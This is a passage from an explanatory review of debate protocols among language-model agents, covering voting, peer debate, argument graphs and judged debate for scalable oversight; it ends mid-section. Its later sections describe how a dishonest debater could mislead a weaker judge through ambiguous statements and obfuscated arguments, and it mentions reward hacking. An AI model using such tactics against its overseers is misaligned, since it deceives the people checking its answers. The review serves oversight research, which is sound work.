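# Argumentation, debate and evidence-based synthesis in teams of language-model agents: what has been shown and where they fail

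## How teams of language models talk, argue and decide

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. It usually chooses its words partly at random, so one model can give different answers to the same question. Differences in training are another source of disagreement between models. An agent team is a group of instances of one or more models that work on the same task and can read each other's output. The team's protocol is the set of rules for when each agent speaks, what it sees, and how the final answer is determined.

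Researchers have tried many protocols since 2022 and have named them loosely. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies of "multi-agent debate" in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found no accepted definition of the term. Some designs aim for consensus, some don't, and in some a judge runs the exchange. Following a single question through several protocols helps show how they differ.

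### One question, five protocols

Ask three agents, A, B and C, in which field Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize. The right answer is chemistry, in 1911; her prize of 1903 was in physics. Suppose A answers chemistry, while B and C answer physics, on the ground that she studied radioactivity and that radioactivity belongs to physics. (Current models would hardly stumble here, but the mechanics are the same when the question is hard.)

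In a majority vote, each agent answers without reading the others' answers, and a program counts the results. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the version in which one model supplies all the answers. They sampled 40 worked solutions per question and kept the most frequent final answer. They expected different lines of correct reasoning to tend to reach the same answer, and mistakes to lead to different ones. This fails in the Curie example, where B and C make the same mistake and physics wins by two to one. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or a letter.

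In agreement-seeking discussion, agents try to reach a common answer, and none is assigned to argue against it. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four agents first record their own opinions, then speak in random order for four rounds, and a majority vote on their final opinions decides the answer. Other designs stop once enough agents agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) compares thresholds of more than half, more than two thirds, and everyone, while Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, uses "consensus" only when no one disagrees. On the Curie question, A might persuade B and C by mentioning that the 1911 prize honoured the discovery of radium and polonium. The rules don't favour that outcome, though, and A might instead give in because it is outnumbered, or all three might compromise on "physics and chemistry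 jointly", which is also wrong.

Peer debate makes the exchange more regular. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had each agent answer alone, then repeatedly update its answer after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalises this design, with y(i, t) as the answer of agent i after round t. In every round, each agent produces y(i, t) from the question and the answers that it and its neighbours gave in round t − 1. After T rounds, a voting rule V picks the team's answer, V(y(1, T), …, y(N, T)). When T is zero, this is a plain majority vote, so majority voting is the natural baseline for debate.

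The Curie team's second round depends on how B and C treat A's first answer. If they trust a remembered prize citation more than their own inference, all three agents will answer chemistry. If they go by the majority, A will probably switch and all three will answer physics. Du and colleagues give an encouraging example in which three agents answered 18, 1001 and 31 to a puzzle about a cube. The correct answer was 31, and all three gave it after one exchange. But the two wrong agents had also disagreed with each other, so the right one faced no majority. Du and colleagues also report that their debates typically converged, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

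The other founding design gives the agents opposing roles. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem that a single model reflecting on its own work seldom produces new ideas once it has settled on an answer. An affirmative debater answers first, a negative debater is instructed to disagree and give its own answer, and a judge decides after each round whether the debate has produced a solution. If it hasn't after three rounds, the judge extracts one from the transcript. On the Curie question, a negative debater told to disagree with "physics" would quickly bring up chemistry. But if the first answer had been right, the negative debater would still have had to propose a wrong alternative, and the result would then depend on the judge. Liang and colleagues found that a moderate level of opposition worked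 better than requiring disagreement on every point.

Judged debate also has two opponents and a judge, but the judge is a person or a weaker model who could not settle the question unaided. If A argues for chemistry and B for physics, C has no part to play. Both debaters can read a biography of Curie, but the judge cannot. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), a debater writes up to 750 characters a turn, of which 250 may be verbatim quotations that the software marks as genuine. The judge gives a probability for each answer after every round and chooses when to stop. A quotes the passage on the 1911 prize. B can quote pages about physics but nothing that rebuts that passage, and an attentive judge notices. The result now depends heavily on A's skill in finding the passage, and not on how many agents believed in physics at the outset.

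In evidence-based synthesis the agents look for sources, record which source backs which claim, and grade the sources; the answer follows the weight of the evidence, whoever brought it. An argument graph is one way to do the weighing. It is a structure of claims joined by attack and support relations, from which a formal rule computes which claims stand, or how strong they are. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, let a model write arguments for and against a claim and give each a base score between 0 and 1. A fixed formula does the rest:

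- Supporters with strengths v1, v2, … combine into s = 1 − (1 − v1)(1 − v2)…, and attackers combine in the same way into a.
- A claim with base score b ends at b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is larger, and at b − b(a − s) if a is larger.
- The system accepts the claim if the result reaches 0.5.

In an example with invented scores, the claim "Curie's second prize was in chemistry" starts with a neutral base score of 0.5. The 1911 citation supports it at 0.9, and the argument that radioactivity belongs to physics attacks it at 0.3. The claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.8, so the team answers chemistry although two of its three members began with physics. However, the number of agents who raise an objection can still affect the result if nobody merges the duplicates. If B and C each enter the physics objection, the combined attack rises to 0.51 and the claim's score drops to about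 0.70. Seven copies would bring it below 0.5.

The graph in Freedman and colleagues' system comes from one model and draws only on what that model learned in training. *MArgE* (2025) joins arguments from several models into one structure, and *ARGORA* (2026) turns a discussion among several agents into a set of graphs. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes several methods, including ArgRAG, whose graph is fully evidence-based because its arguments come from retrieved documents.

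### Two aims that share the word "debate"

Du and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues, wanted better answers from existing models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) instead addresses how people can train a system on questions whose answers they cannot check. It proposes a contest in which two agents argue, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning agent. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, honest argument should be the winning strategy. The debate is used for training, and afterwards the agents can answer questions without debating. The general problem of accurately supervising systems that know or can do more than their supervisor is called scalable oversight.

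A result about one aim is weak evidence about the other, mainly because the experiments measure different things. Peer-debate studies measure how often the team is right, while judged-debate studies measure how often the judge is right, usually with one debater assigned the wrong answer to defend. If peer debate raised a team's accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, we still wouldn't know whether a weaker reader could resist an agent deliberately arguing for a falsehood, since no agent in the team was trying to do that. Similarly, a judge who cannot see a text may do better after hearing a debate about it without the debaters' own answers necessarily improving, since they had the text all along.

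Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after the debaters have been trained to a stable state. Their own experiments, like most, prompt existing models to debate without this training. Peer debate doesn't need the training, but it has no comparable theoretical guarantee.

Both can include a judge, so the presence of one doesn't reliably tell them apart. Liang and colleagues use a judge, usually the same model as the debaters, to produce the team's answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) use a judge weaker than the debaters and ask whether its verdicts would make good training rewards. In their format, a proposer offers a solution and a critic (an agent whose task is to assess or attack another agent's answer) says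 whether it agrees, rather than each arguing an assigned side.

### What a result has to beat

A team should at least do better than a single answer from one of its members, and in the early papers it did. Du and colleagues reported 81.8 percent accuracy on arithmetic problems for debate, against 67.0 for one agent and 69.0 for a vote. Liang and colleagues reported 37.0 percent on trick questions for debate, against 26.0 for one answer and 29.5 for a vote over samples. In later tests, Choi and colleagues, among others, found that most such gains came from the voting.

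A vote over samples is therefore the more informative comparison, provided the computing budgets match. Three agents that answer and then revise once have generated six answers, and they had longer inputs to read when revising. A fair vote should get six samples, or as many as can be produced with the same number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). In the vote that Du and colleagues used, the same three agents each answered only once.

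Matching the team's best member is a harder standard. Organisational psychologists call it weak synergy when a group beats its members' average and strong synergy when it matches or beats its best member. Pappu and colleagues measure the shortfall as (best member − team) / best member, so a team that scores 72 percent when its best member scores 80 has a shortfall of 10 percent. On the Curie question, no protocol can do better than A alone, so the most a team can do is preserve A's information.

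Judged debate is measured by the judge's accuracy, so it needs different baselines. One is the judge answering without help. Another is the judge answering with full access to the source text, which shows how much room there was for improvement. Debate is also usually compared with consultancy, in which a single agent argues for one answer before the same judge. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy and had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. This was meant to imitate a worst case of current training methods, in which the human rater cannot see an expert's errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to everyday use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

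Consultancy is probably too easy for debate to beat, as Kenton and colleagues concede, because the setup sometimes gives the consultant the wrong answer to argue for, and a persuasive consultant then makes the judge less accurate. In open consultancy, the agent argues for the answer it would have chosen anyway, so comparing debate with this version is closer to comparing it with an ordinary helpful model.

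### Who knows what

Information asymmetry means that one party has facts another lacks, as when the debaters have read a biography and the judge has not. Kenton and colleagues distinguish it from a gap in ability, where the judge and debaters see the same material but the debaters are better at the task. Under information asymmetry, any advantage for debate may come solely from the debaters quoting the text well.

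The hidden-profile task tests whether a team can pool its facts. Each member knows something the others don't, the facts they all share favour a wrong option, and the team can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents must choose between a town across a bridge, a town through a tunnel and a school on a hill. All four know that the first town has hotels with supplies and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails up the hill. Only the first agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel, and only the fourth knows that a fire blocks the truck. Together these facts rule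 out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving the school, which can still be reached by the driveway. More votes would not help, because no agent has enough facts to choose correctly alone. Most benchmark tests of peer debate show every agent the same question, so they cannot measure how well a team pools facts.

### What each kind of study can show

Theoretical results on debate depend on assumptions that real models may not meet. Choi and colleagues prove that debate does not change the expected belief in the right answer among idealised agents that treat each neighbour's answer as one more count in favour of that answer. Experiments have to test whether real models update this way. Irving and colleagues call their own results from complexity theory "analogies only".

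Benchmark tests, which run protocols on questions with known answers, are the best way to find out which protocol scores higher. They give little evidence about why, and their findings are specific to the models and questions used. Their samples are also often small. Du and colleagues used one hundred grade-school problems, on which debate scored 85 percent and voting 81, a gap about as large as the error they report for either figure. Team experiments, such as those of Pappu and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, give better evidence about causes because the experimenters control which agent holds which fact.

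*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) used transcripts of debates on 50 opinion questions to compare how much agreement the agents declared, what they wrote and whether their positions changed. Because the questions have no right answers, such a study can show that a debate changed few positions but not whether changing them would have been an improvement, and Qian makes no claim about answer quality.

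Testing whether debate helps people requires human subjects. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who had not read a story chose the right answer to a question about it 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. The debaters were also people, many from a university debating team, standing in for future AI systems. The experiment had 19 participants in all. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the difference disappeared. The result is good evidence about skilled debaters on reading questions, but applying it to superhuman systems on questions no one can check would be a large extrapolation.

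The central hope of judged debate is that training models to win will teach them to be honest, and only training runs test this directly. They can also reveal problems that prompted models would rarely show, such as reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. However, training runs cost more than prompting, and a run that ends well may have stopped before any problems appeared.

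Some organisations have built critics or debates into a product or research tool and reported the results. These reports can show that a design works with real tasks, costs and users. Most do not compare the system with the same system without the critic or debate, and the operator chooses what to publish. A reported gain may therefore come from the model, the tools or the extra computing as easily as from the argument between the agents.

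## What can be proved about discussion among equals

Voting is the baseline for peer debate, so a proof that debate helps or doesn't help has to start from what voting achieves by itself.

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right with probability 0.7. The majority is right if at least three of them are. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309, exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360, and all five with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a single agent. With three agents the figure is 78 percent, and with fifteen it is 95 percent. But if each agent is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority vote among five is less accurate than a single agent, at 32 percent.

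Choi and colleagues prove that if the right answer is likelier than each wrong one, its chance of winning the vote approaches certainty as the team grows. With more than two possible answers, this holds even if the right one's probability is below one half. The guarantee is weak for small teams. With three options at probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it gives no bound until there are more than 300 voters. A sharper version, for agents that are right more than half the time, guarantees the five voters above only a 33 percent chance of choosing the right answer.

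### Shared mistakes

Voters who make the same mistakes add less than independent ones. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' correctness, the share of right votes in a team of N varies as much as it would among N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. At ρ = 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, found an extreme case using small models to judge whether solutions were correct. They formed all ten possible three-member juries from their five best judges. The best jury was right in 89.61 percent of cases, barely more than the best single judge's 89.55 percent, because the judges mostly failed on the same items.

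How much a vote gains depends on how the agents come to share mistakes, as well as on the correlation between them. Suppose that in 30 percent of cases all five agents repeat a single answer, and otherwise they answer independently. The vote is then right about 80 percent of the time. Suppose instead that the agents never copy, but each is right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and 45 percent of the time on the other half. Their average is still 70 percent and the correlation is still about 0.3, yet the vote is right only 70.3 percent of the time, because voting lowers accuracy on the hard questions by nearly as much as it raises it on the easy ones. Repeated samples from one model are probably closer to the second case.

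### Why counting answers leaves beliefs unchanged on average

The main theorem of Choi and colleagues concerns agents that learn from a debate only by counting answers. Each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight and answers at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. (Formally, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those weights, then draws an answer using them.) After each round, the agent counts how many times it and its neighbours gave each answer in that round, and adds that count to the answer's weight.

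Suppose three such agents answer the Curie question, each with a weight of 3 on chemistry, the right answer, and 2 on physics. Each answers chemistry with probability 0.6. If all three do so, every agent's weights become 6 and 2, and its belief in chemistry rises to 0.75. If two do, the belief becomes 0.625; if one does, 0.5; if none does, 0.375. These outcomes have probabilities 0.216, 0.432, 0.288 and 0.064, so the average new belief, weighted by probability, is exactly 0.6.

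The same happens with any numbers. Suppose an agent with total weight S and belief p in the right answer reads n answers. If its neighbours hold the same belief on average, it can expect np of those answers to be right. Its expected new belief is then (Sp + np) / (S + n), which equals p. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale, meaning that the expected next value is the current one, whatever has happened so far. A single debate can still move a long way, since a few lucky early answers pull everyone towards chemistry and a few unlucky ones pull everyone towards physics, but these movements cancel when averaged over many debates.

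The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. This holds when identical agents all read each other, but it can fail when each agent reads only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each starting with a weight of 1 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one. If only the first agent answers correctly, the agent opposite doesn't see that answer and its belief in the right answer falls to 0.2, while the other three agents are at 0.4. In the next round, the agent at 0.2 is expected to rise to 0.25 and each of its two neighbours to fall to 0.375, which leaves the team's expected average unchanged.

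Mixed teams of strong and weak agents behave similarly when all agents have the same total weight. The weak agents improve at the strong ones' expense, and the team's average belief stays level. Unequal weights change this, because an agent with more total weight moves less. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.9 and a total weight of 10 talks to one with a belief of 0.5 and a total weight of 2. The first agent's expected belief falls to 0.87 and the second's rises to 0.60, so the average rises from 0.70 to about 0.73. If the weights were swapped, the average would fall. Under this model, a mixed team gains from discussion if its stronger agents have more total weight.

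The theorem is about the average agent's accuracy, and the team's vote can get worse while that stays the same. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which presents a method for comparing agent teams with single models at equal budgets, proves this for agents that sometimes copy a randomly chosen peer. Average accuracy doesn't change, but the agents' answers become more correlated every round until they all agree, and the agreed answer is right only as often as a single agent's first answer. Five agents that are each right 70 percent of the time would score 84 percent by voting at the start, but only 70 percent once they all agree. If each agent copies a peer half the time, the five are equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters after only two exchanges.

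Real models follow the counting rule only roughly. Choi and colleagues tracked the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and describe the curves as essentially flat. This is true on most tests. For example, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went from 79.0 to 78.7 percent on a sentence-completion test. But on formal logic the same model fell steadily from 49 to 40 percent, which is probably too large a drop to be chance on 126 questions, and Llama-3.1-8B rose from 63 to 70 percent on arithmetic after one exchange. *When Debate Helps* (2026) treats the martingale as a null hypothesis and finds that it describes Qwen2.5-3B well, while the newer Qwen3-4B keeps gaining over a vote from round to round. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so these tests don't show how well the theorem describes current models.

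### Update rules that escape the theorem

When agents update by counting their peers' answers, a right answer has no more influence than a wrong one with the same number of supporters. An update rule can avoid the theorem's conclusion only if it somehow favours right answers, so each proposed way around the theorem depends on its source of information about which answers are right.

Choi and colleagues first tested debate with an oracle, which locks in an agent's answer once it is correct and leaves wrong answers open to change. This worked very well, but it requires knowing the correct answers. They then used the majority's answer as a stand-in for the correct one. In one variant, an agent keeps its answer whenever it matches the previous round's majority. In another, it adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30 percent. Both variants improved on ordinary debate, but on average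 neither did better than a simple vote at the start. This is to be expected, because the majority's answer is the only new signal in these rules and the initial vote already uses it.

Confidence is a more promising signal. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, replace each count of 1 with the speaker's stated confidence. They prove that the expected belief in the right answer then rises if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones. In the Curie example, if right answers come with confidence 0.8 and wrong ones with 0.5, the expected belief after one round is about 0.63 instead of 0.60.

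Untrained models barely meet that condition. On hard questions, Llama-3.1-8B stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 64 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Zhu and colleagues raised both figures to about 75 percent by rewarding the models for accurate confidence. They also had to train the models to take account of each other's confidence, because a model can report its own confidence accurately and still ignore that of the other models.

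Their other proposal changes only the initial answers. They draw ten and start the debate with the five that differ most. With Qwen2.5-7B agents, this raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79 to 91 percent. Their proof that it helps assumes that a team with more distinct answers is at least as likely to end up right, which is doubtful on easy questions. If eight of the ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, a random five contains four right answers on average, while the most varied five contains three. Agents that simply go by the number of votes would do worse with the varied set. The assumption is more plausible on hard questions, where the right answer may be a rare one.

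Agents may also judge the arguments they read. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a term to the update for each agent's private critique of the debate, and proves that the expected belief rises if the critique favours the right answer on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale theorem alongside a 2025 result by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept that connects the question with the agents' answers. They prove that debate beats the initial vote under certain conditions. The two theorems start from different assumptions, so both can be correct. Language models do read each other's reasons, so the counting model is wrong in that respect. Experiments are needed to show whether reading those reasons moves the models towards the truth more than away from it.

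### When everyone has the same evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves a result that doesn't depend on how agents update. If the agents' private evidence reveals nothing about the answer beyond what the evidence they all share does, then no exchange between them, however long, can add information about the answer. An agent composes each message from what it has been given, what it has read and some random choices, none of which adds information about the answer beyond the shared evidence. An ideal reasoner would therefore do just as well with the shared evidence alone as with the transcript added.

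The result is narrower than it sounds because language models are not ideal reasoners. The number 8,051 determines its own factors, so a message stating them adds no information in this sense. But finding them takes work, and if one agent announces 83 × 97, another can check it with a single multiplication. Communication can therefore be a good use of computation even when it carries no new evidence. Drawing more samples or letting one model think for longer also uses computation, and the proposition doesn't rank these options. It also doesn't cover teams that can run code or consult outside sources during the exchange.

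Which cases the proposition covers also depends on what counts as evidence. Three copies of one model with the same prompt have the same information, so when agent A recalls Curie's prize citation and the other two don't, A has only done better at retrieving what they all share. Models with different training may have learned different facts, and it seems reasonable to count those as private evidence.

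Private evidence can be informative in combination even when no single piece is informative alone. Suppose three agents each see one coin toss and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two of the tosses give no information about the answer, but all three determine it. Agents can gain information from each other's private evidence only if they mention what they know and use what they hear, which they often fail to do in experiments with divided evidence.

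### Correcting and spoiling

A discussion changes some wrong answers into right ones and some right answers into wrong ones. Let a be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during a round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. If a share p of the agents is right before the round, the expected share afterward is p + a(1 − p) − bp. The round raises the expected share only if a(1 − p) is larger than bp, which means p must be below a / (a + b).

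With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 75 percent. A team whose members are right 60 percent of the time gains 12 percentage points from correction and loses 6 from spoiling, so it rises to 66 percent. A team at 85 percent gains 4.5 points and loses 8.5, so it falls to 81 percent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that further rounds keep moving both teams towards the threshold if a + b is at most 1. In this example, each round closes 40 percent of the remaining distance. A protocol that helps a weak team can therefore harm a strong one, even when correction is three times as likely as spoiling, because the strong team has few wrong answers to correct.

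Even the team whose agents each have an accuracy of 0.60 may not benefit from the exchange. Five such agents, answering independently, already reach 0.68 by majority vote. If the exchange raises each agent's accuracy to 0.66 but also brings them all to the same answer, the team's accuracy is 0.66.

A reliable checker changes the outcome more than better conversation would. If the checker accepts 90 percent of changes to a right answer and 20 percent of changes to a wrong one, the rates of these changes become 0.27 and 0.02, and the threshold rises to 0.93. In a fair comparison, the voting baseline would get the same checker.

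The jury results of Laddha and colleagues are consistent with this account but do not test it, because they did not estimate the two rates. Their judges scored well over 80 percent before debating, and no debate they tried beat its strongest member. The best debate scored 87.0 percent, using a model that scored 87.8 percent alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can displace a right one.

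Estimating a and b from transcripts is hard because a model can change its answer without being persuaded. Suppose a model is right 70 percent of the time and answers again without reading anything. It turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability 0.7 and a right answer into a wrong one with probability 0.3. Someone counting these changes would find a = 0.7 and b = 0.3 and might attribute them to persuasion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore asks for a control run without communication.

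The least realistic assumption is that a and b stay the same whatever the other agents think. In one of the *PACE* experiments, an agent whose four peers shared its wrong answer abandoned it 4 percent of the time, against 63 percent when it read unrelated messages instead. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compares constant influence with two alternatives. Under linear influence, the chance of correction is a times the share of peers who are right, and the chance of spoiling is b times the share who are wrong. Under convex influence both shares are squared, so that large majorities count disproportionately. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1 as before, and assuming that every agent's peers are right as often as the team is on average, one round has these effects:

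| How peers influence an agent | Team at 0.60 | Team at 0.85 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.66 | 0.81 | Both approach 0.75 |
| Linear | 0.65 | 0.88 | Both approach 1 |
| Convex | 0.63 | 0.88 | Both approach 1; a team starting below 0.25 approaches 0 |

In the linear case, the expected change in accuracy is (a − b)p(1 − p), where p is the team's current accuracy and a and b measure how persuasive correct and wrong arguments are. If a is larger than b, the team is expected to improve at every accuracy between 0 and 1. If they are equal, the expected change is zero and accuracy is again a martingale. If b is larger, the team is expected to decline at every accuracy between 0 and 1. The gains of Qwen3-4B would fit a larger a, and the decline of Qwen2.5-7B on formal logic would fit a larger b, so the balance probably depends on the model and the task.

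Even here, an agent can only learn the right answer from a peer that has it, so linear influence corrects nothing on a question that every agent gets wrong. Conformity is also easy to mistake for good judgement. A competent team's majority is right on most questions, so an agent that always follows the majority will appear to respond to good arguments. Telling the two apart requires questions on which only a minority has the right answer.

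### How many votes a debate costs

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gives a formula for sizing a vote to match a debate's token budget. Let a single sample cost c tokens for the prompt and ℓ for the completion (the text the model writes). A debate among K agents over T rounds, counting the first independent answers as a round, makes KT calls and so costs at least KT(c + ℓ). From the second round on, each agent also reads K − 1 messages of length ℓ, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ in total. Dividing by the cost of one sample gives the number of samples that use as many tokens as the debate:

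k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, where r = ℓ / (c + ℓ)

Here r is the completion's share of a sample. With three agents, three rounds and r = ½, k is 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × ½ = 15. If every agent rereads the whole history instead of only the previous round, k rises to 22.5.

If each sample is right 70 percent of the time and errors are independent, a vote among fifteen samples is right 95 percent of the time. To match that with a final vote, the three debaters would each have to be right about 86 percent of the time if their errors were still independent, or 95 percent if they had all come to agree. Voting is much easier to beat on questions where a model's most common answer is wrong, because extra votes make that answer more likely to win. Debate could help most on these questions, if a correct minority can persuade the others.

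The formula treats all tokens alike. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so debate looks better when the methods are compared by price. Voting looks better when they are compared by waiting time, because samples can run in parallel while each round of a debate must wait for the previous one.

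## What can be proved about debate before a judge

Agents in a peer debate can give up a correct answer by copying one another, but judged debate does not reward agreement. In the game that Irving and colleagues defined, two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises Alice's chance of winning lowers Bob's by the same amount. Neither has to lie, and both may give the same answer.

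The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or weather, and doesn't need to if both debaters use their best arguments. If Bob had no answer to the passport problem, the judge couldn't go to Bali, however good its beaches were. The judge can therefore decide from a single line of argument between strong opponents, without exploring the huge tree of arguments they could have made.

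Complexity theory makes this precise by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a program can solve alone form the class P. If an agent can give it a proposed solution to check, it can also decide the problems in NP, such as whether three colours are enough to colour a map. With a debate of polynomially many turns, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

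The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written as a question about a game: is there a first move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a second move for Alice, and so on, after which the program outputs "yes"? If there is, Alice can force a "yes" whatever Bob does, and otherwise Bob can prevent it. The debater who is right therefore wins under perfect play.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

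Irving and colleagues illustrate the result by counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64. There are 18, but she has wrongly counted 57 (3 × 19) as a prime. In each round, she splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes.

| Disputed range and Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Her count for the upper half | True counts | Bob picks |
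|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63: 19 | 11 | 8 | 11 and 7 | Upper |
| 32–63: 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 and 3 | Upper |
| 48–63: 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | Upper |
| 56–63: 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Lower |
| 56–59: 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 1 | Lower |
| 56–57: 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | Upper |

If the number Alice has already claimed is false, at least one of her two new counts must also be false, because they have to add up to that number. The judge checks six additions and then whether 57 is prime. Forty rounds would be enough for a count of the primes below a trillion.

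But Bob has to know which half is false. In this example he can count the primes himself, and in the theorem he has unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and most of the later theory deals with cases where Bob knows that Alice is wrong but can't tell where.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics problems before human judges. Barnes and Christiano had developed rules against several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning is convenient. Their remedy against this for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question a copy that doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

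They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which few steps of the long argument are wrong. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can choose a number X and argue that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which.

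Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1 percent chance of finding the flaw, and would have to check 950 steps for a 95 percent chance. The judge sees much the same thing when the argument is sound and a dishonest opponent insists that it contains an error, because nearly every step the judge checks is correct in both cases.

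Barnes and Christiano didn't think the RSA example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and stop treating Bob's silence as a concession. The physics arguments worried them more, because they found no reliable way to tell the dishonest ones from the honest ones. They say a debater can build such an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely if it is wrong, arguing that the subclaim supports the answer, and repeating this many times. This evidence comes from people debating a small set of questions, so it shows that the tactic is available but not how often trained models would use it.

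They concluded that a debate can be trusted only if the argument is either small enough to search for flaws or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make the conclusion false. Later replies have mostly developed one of these two conditions.

### Writing the whole argument out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require Alice to write out her full argument in steps small enough for a person to judge one at a time. Bob reads it and points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Obfuscation no longer works, because Bob can find the flaw with about as much effort as Alice needed to write the argument. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length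 of the argument.

The proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Some theorems show how a weak verifier can check the work of a single powerful prover, but they apply to precisely defined computations and fail when the computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. The proofs therefore need two debaters, whose competition makes efficient checking possible again.

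Human judgements are also noisy. Irving and colleagues left open how to stop a debater from making each random step of a simulation look plausible while steering the whole towards a very unlikely result. In the doubly-efficient protocol, Alice states the probability of each outcome, and she and Bob generate the random number together, so neither can steer it alone. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks one of her probabilities is wrong, and the judge then samples human judgements to check it. The main theorem for noisy judgements was verified in Lean, a computer proof checker.

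However, the number of samples can be very large even though it is constant. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reprints this protocol with its constants. Suppose that shifting the judgements' probabilities by some amount shifts the final answer's probability by at most the same amount. The judge must then detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's stated probability, and the protocol prescribes tens of millions of samples for this. A tighter proof might greatly reduce that number, but the procedure in the current theorem is impractical.

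The more basic limitation is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may have a short justification that another model could follow, while the version a person could judge is too long to produce. The debaters would then have to use large subclaims and expand only some of them, which exposes the debate to obfuscation again.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

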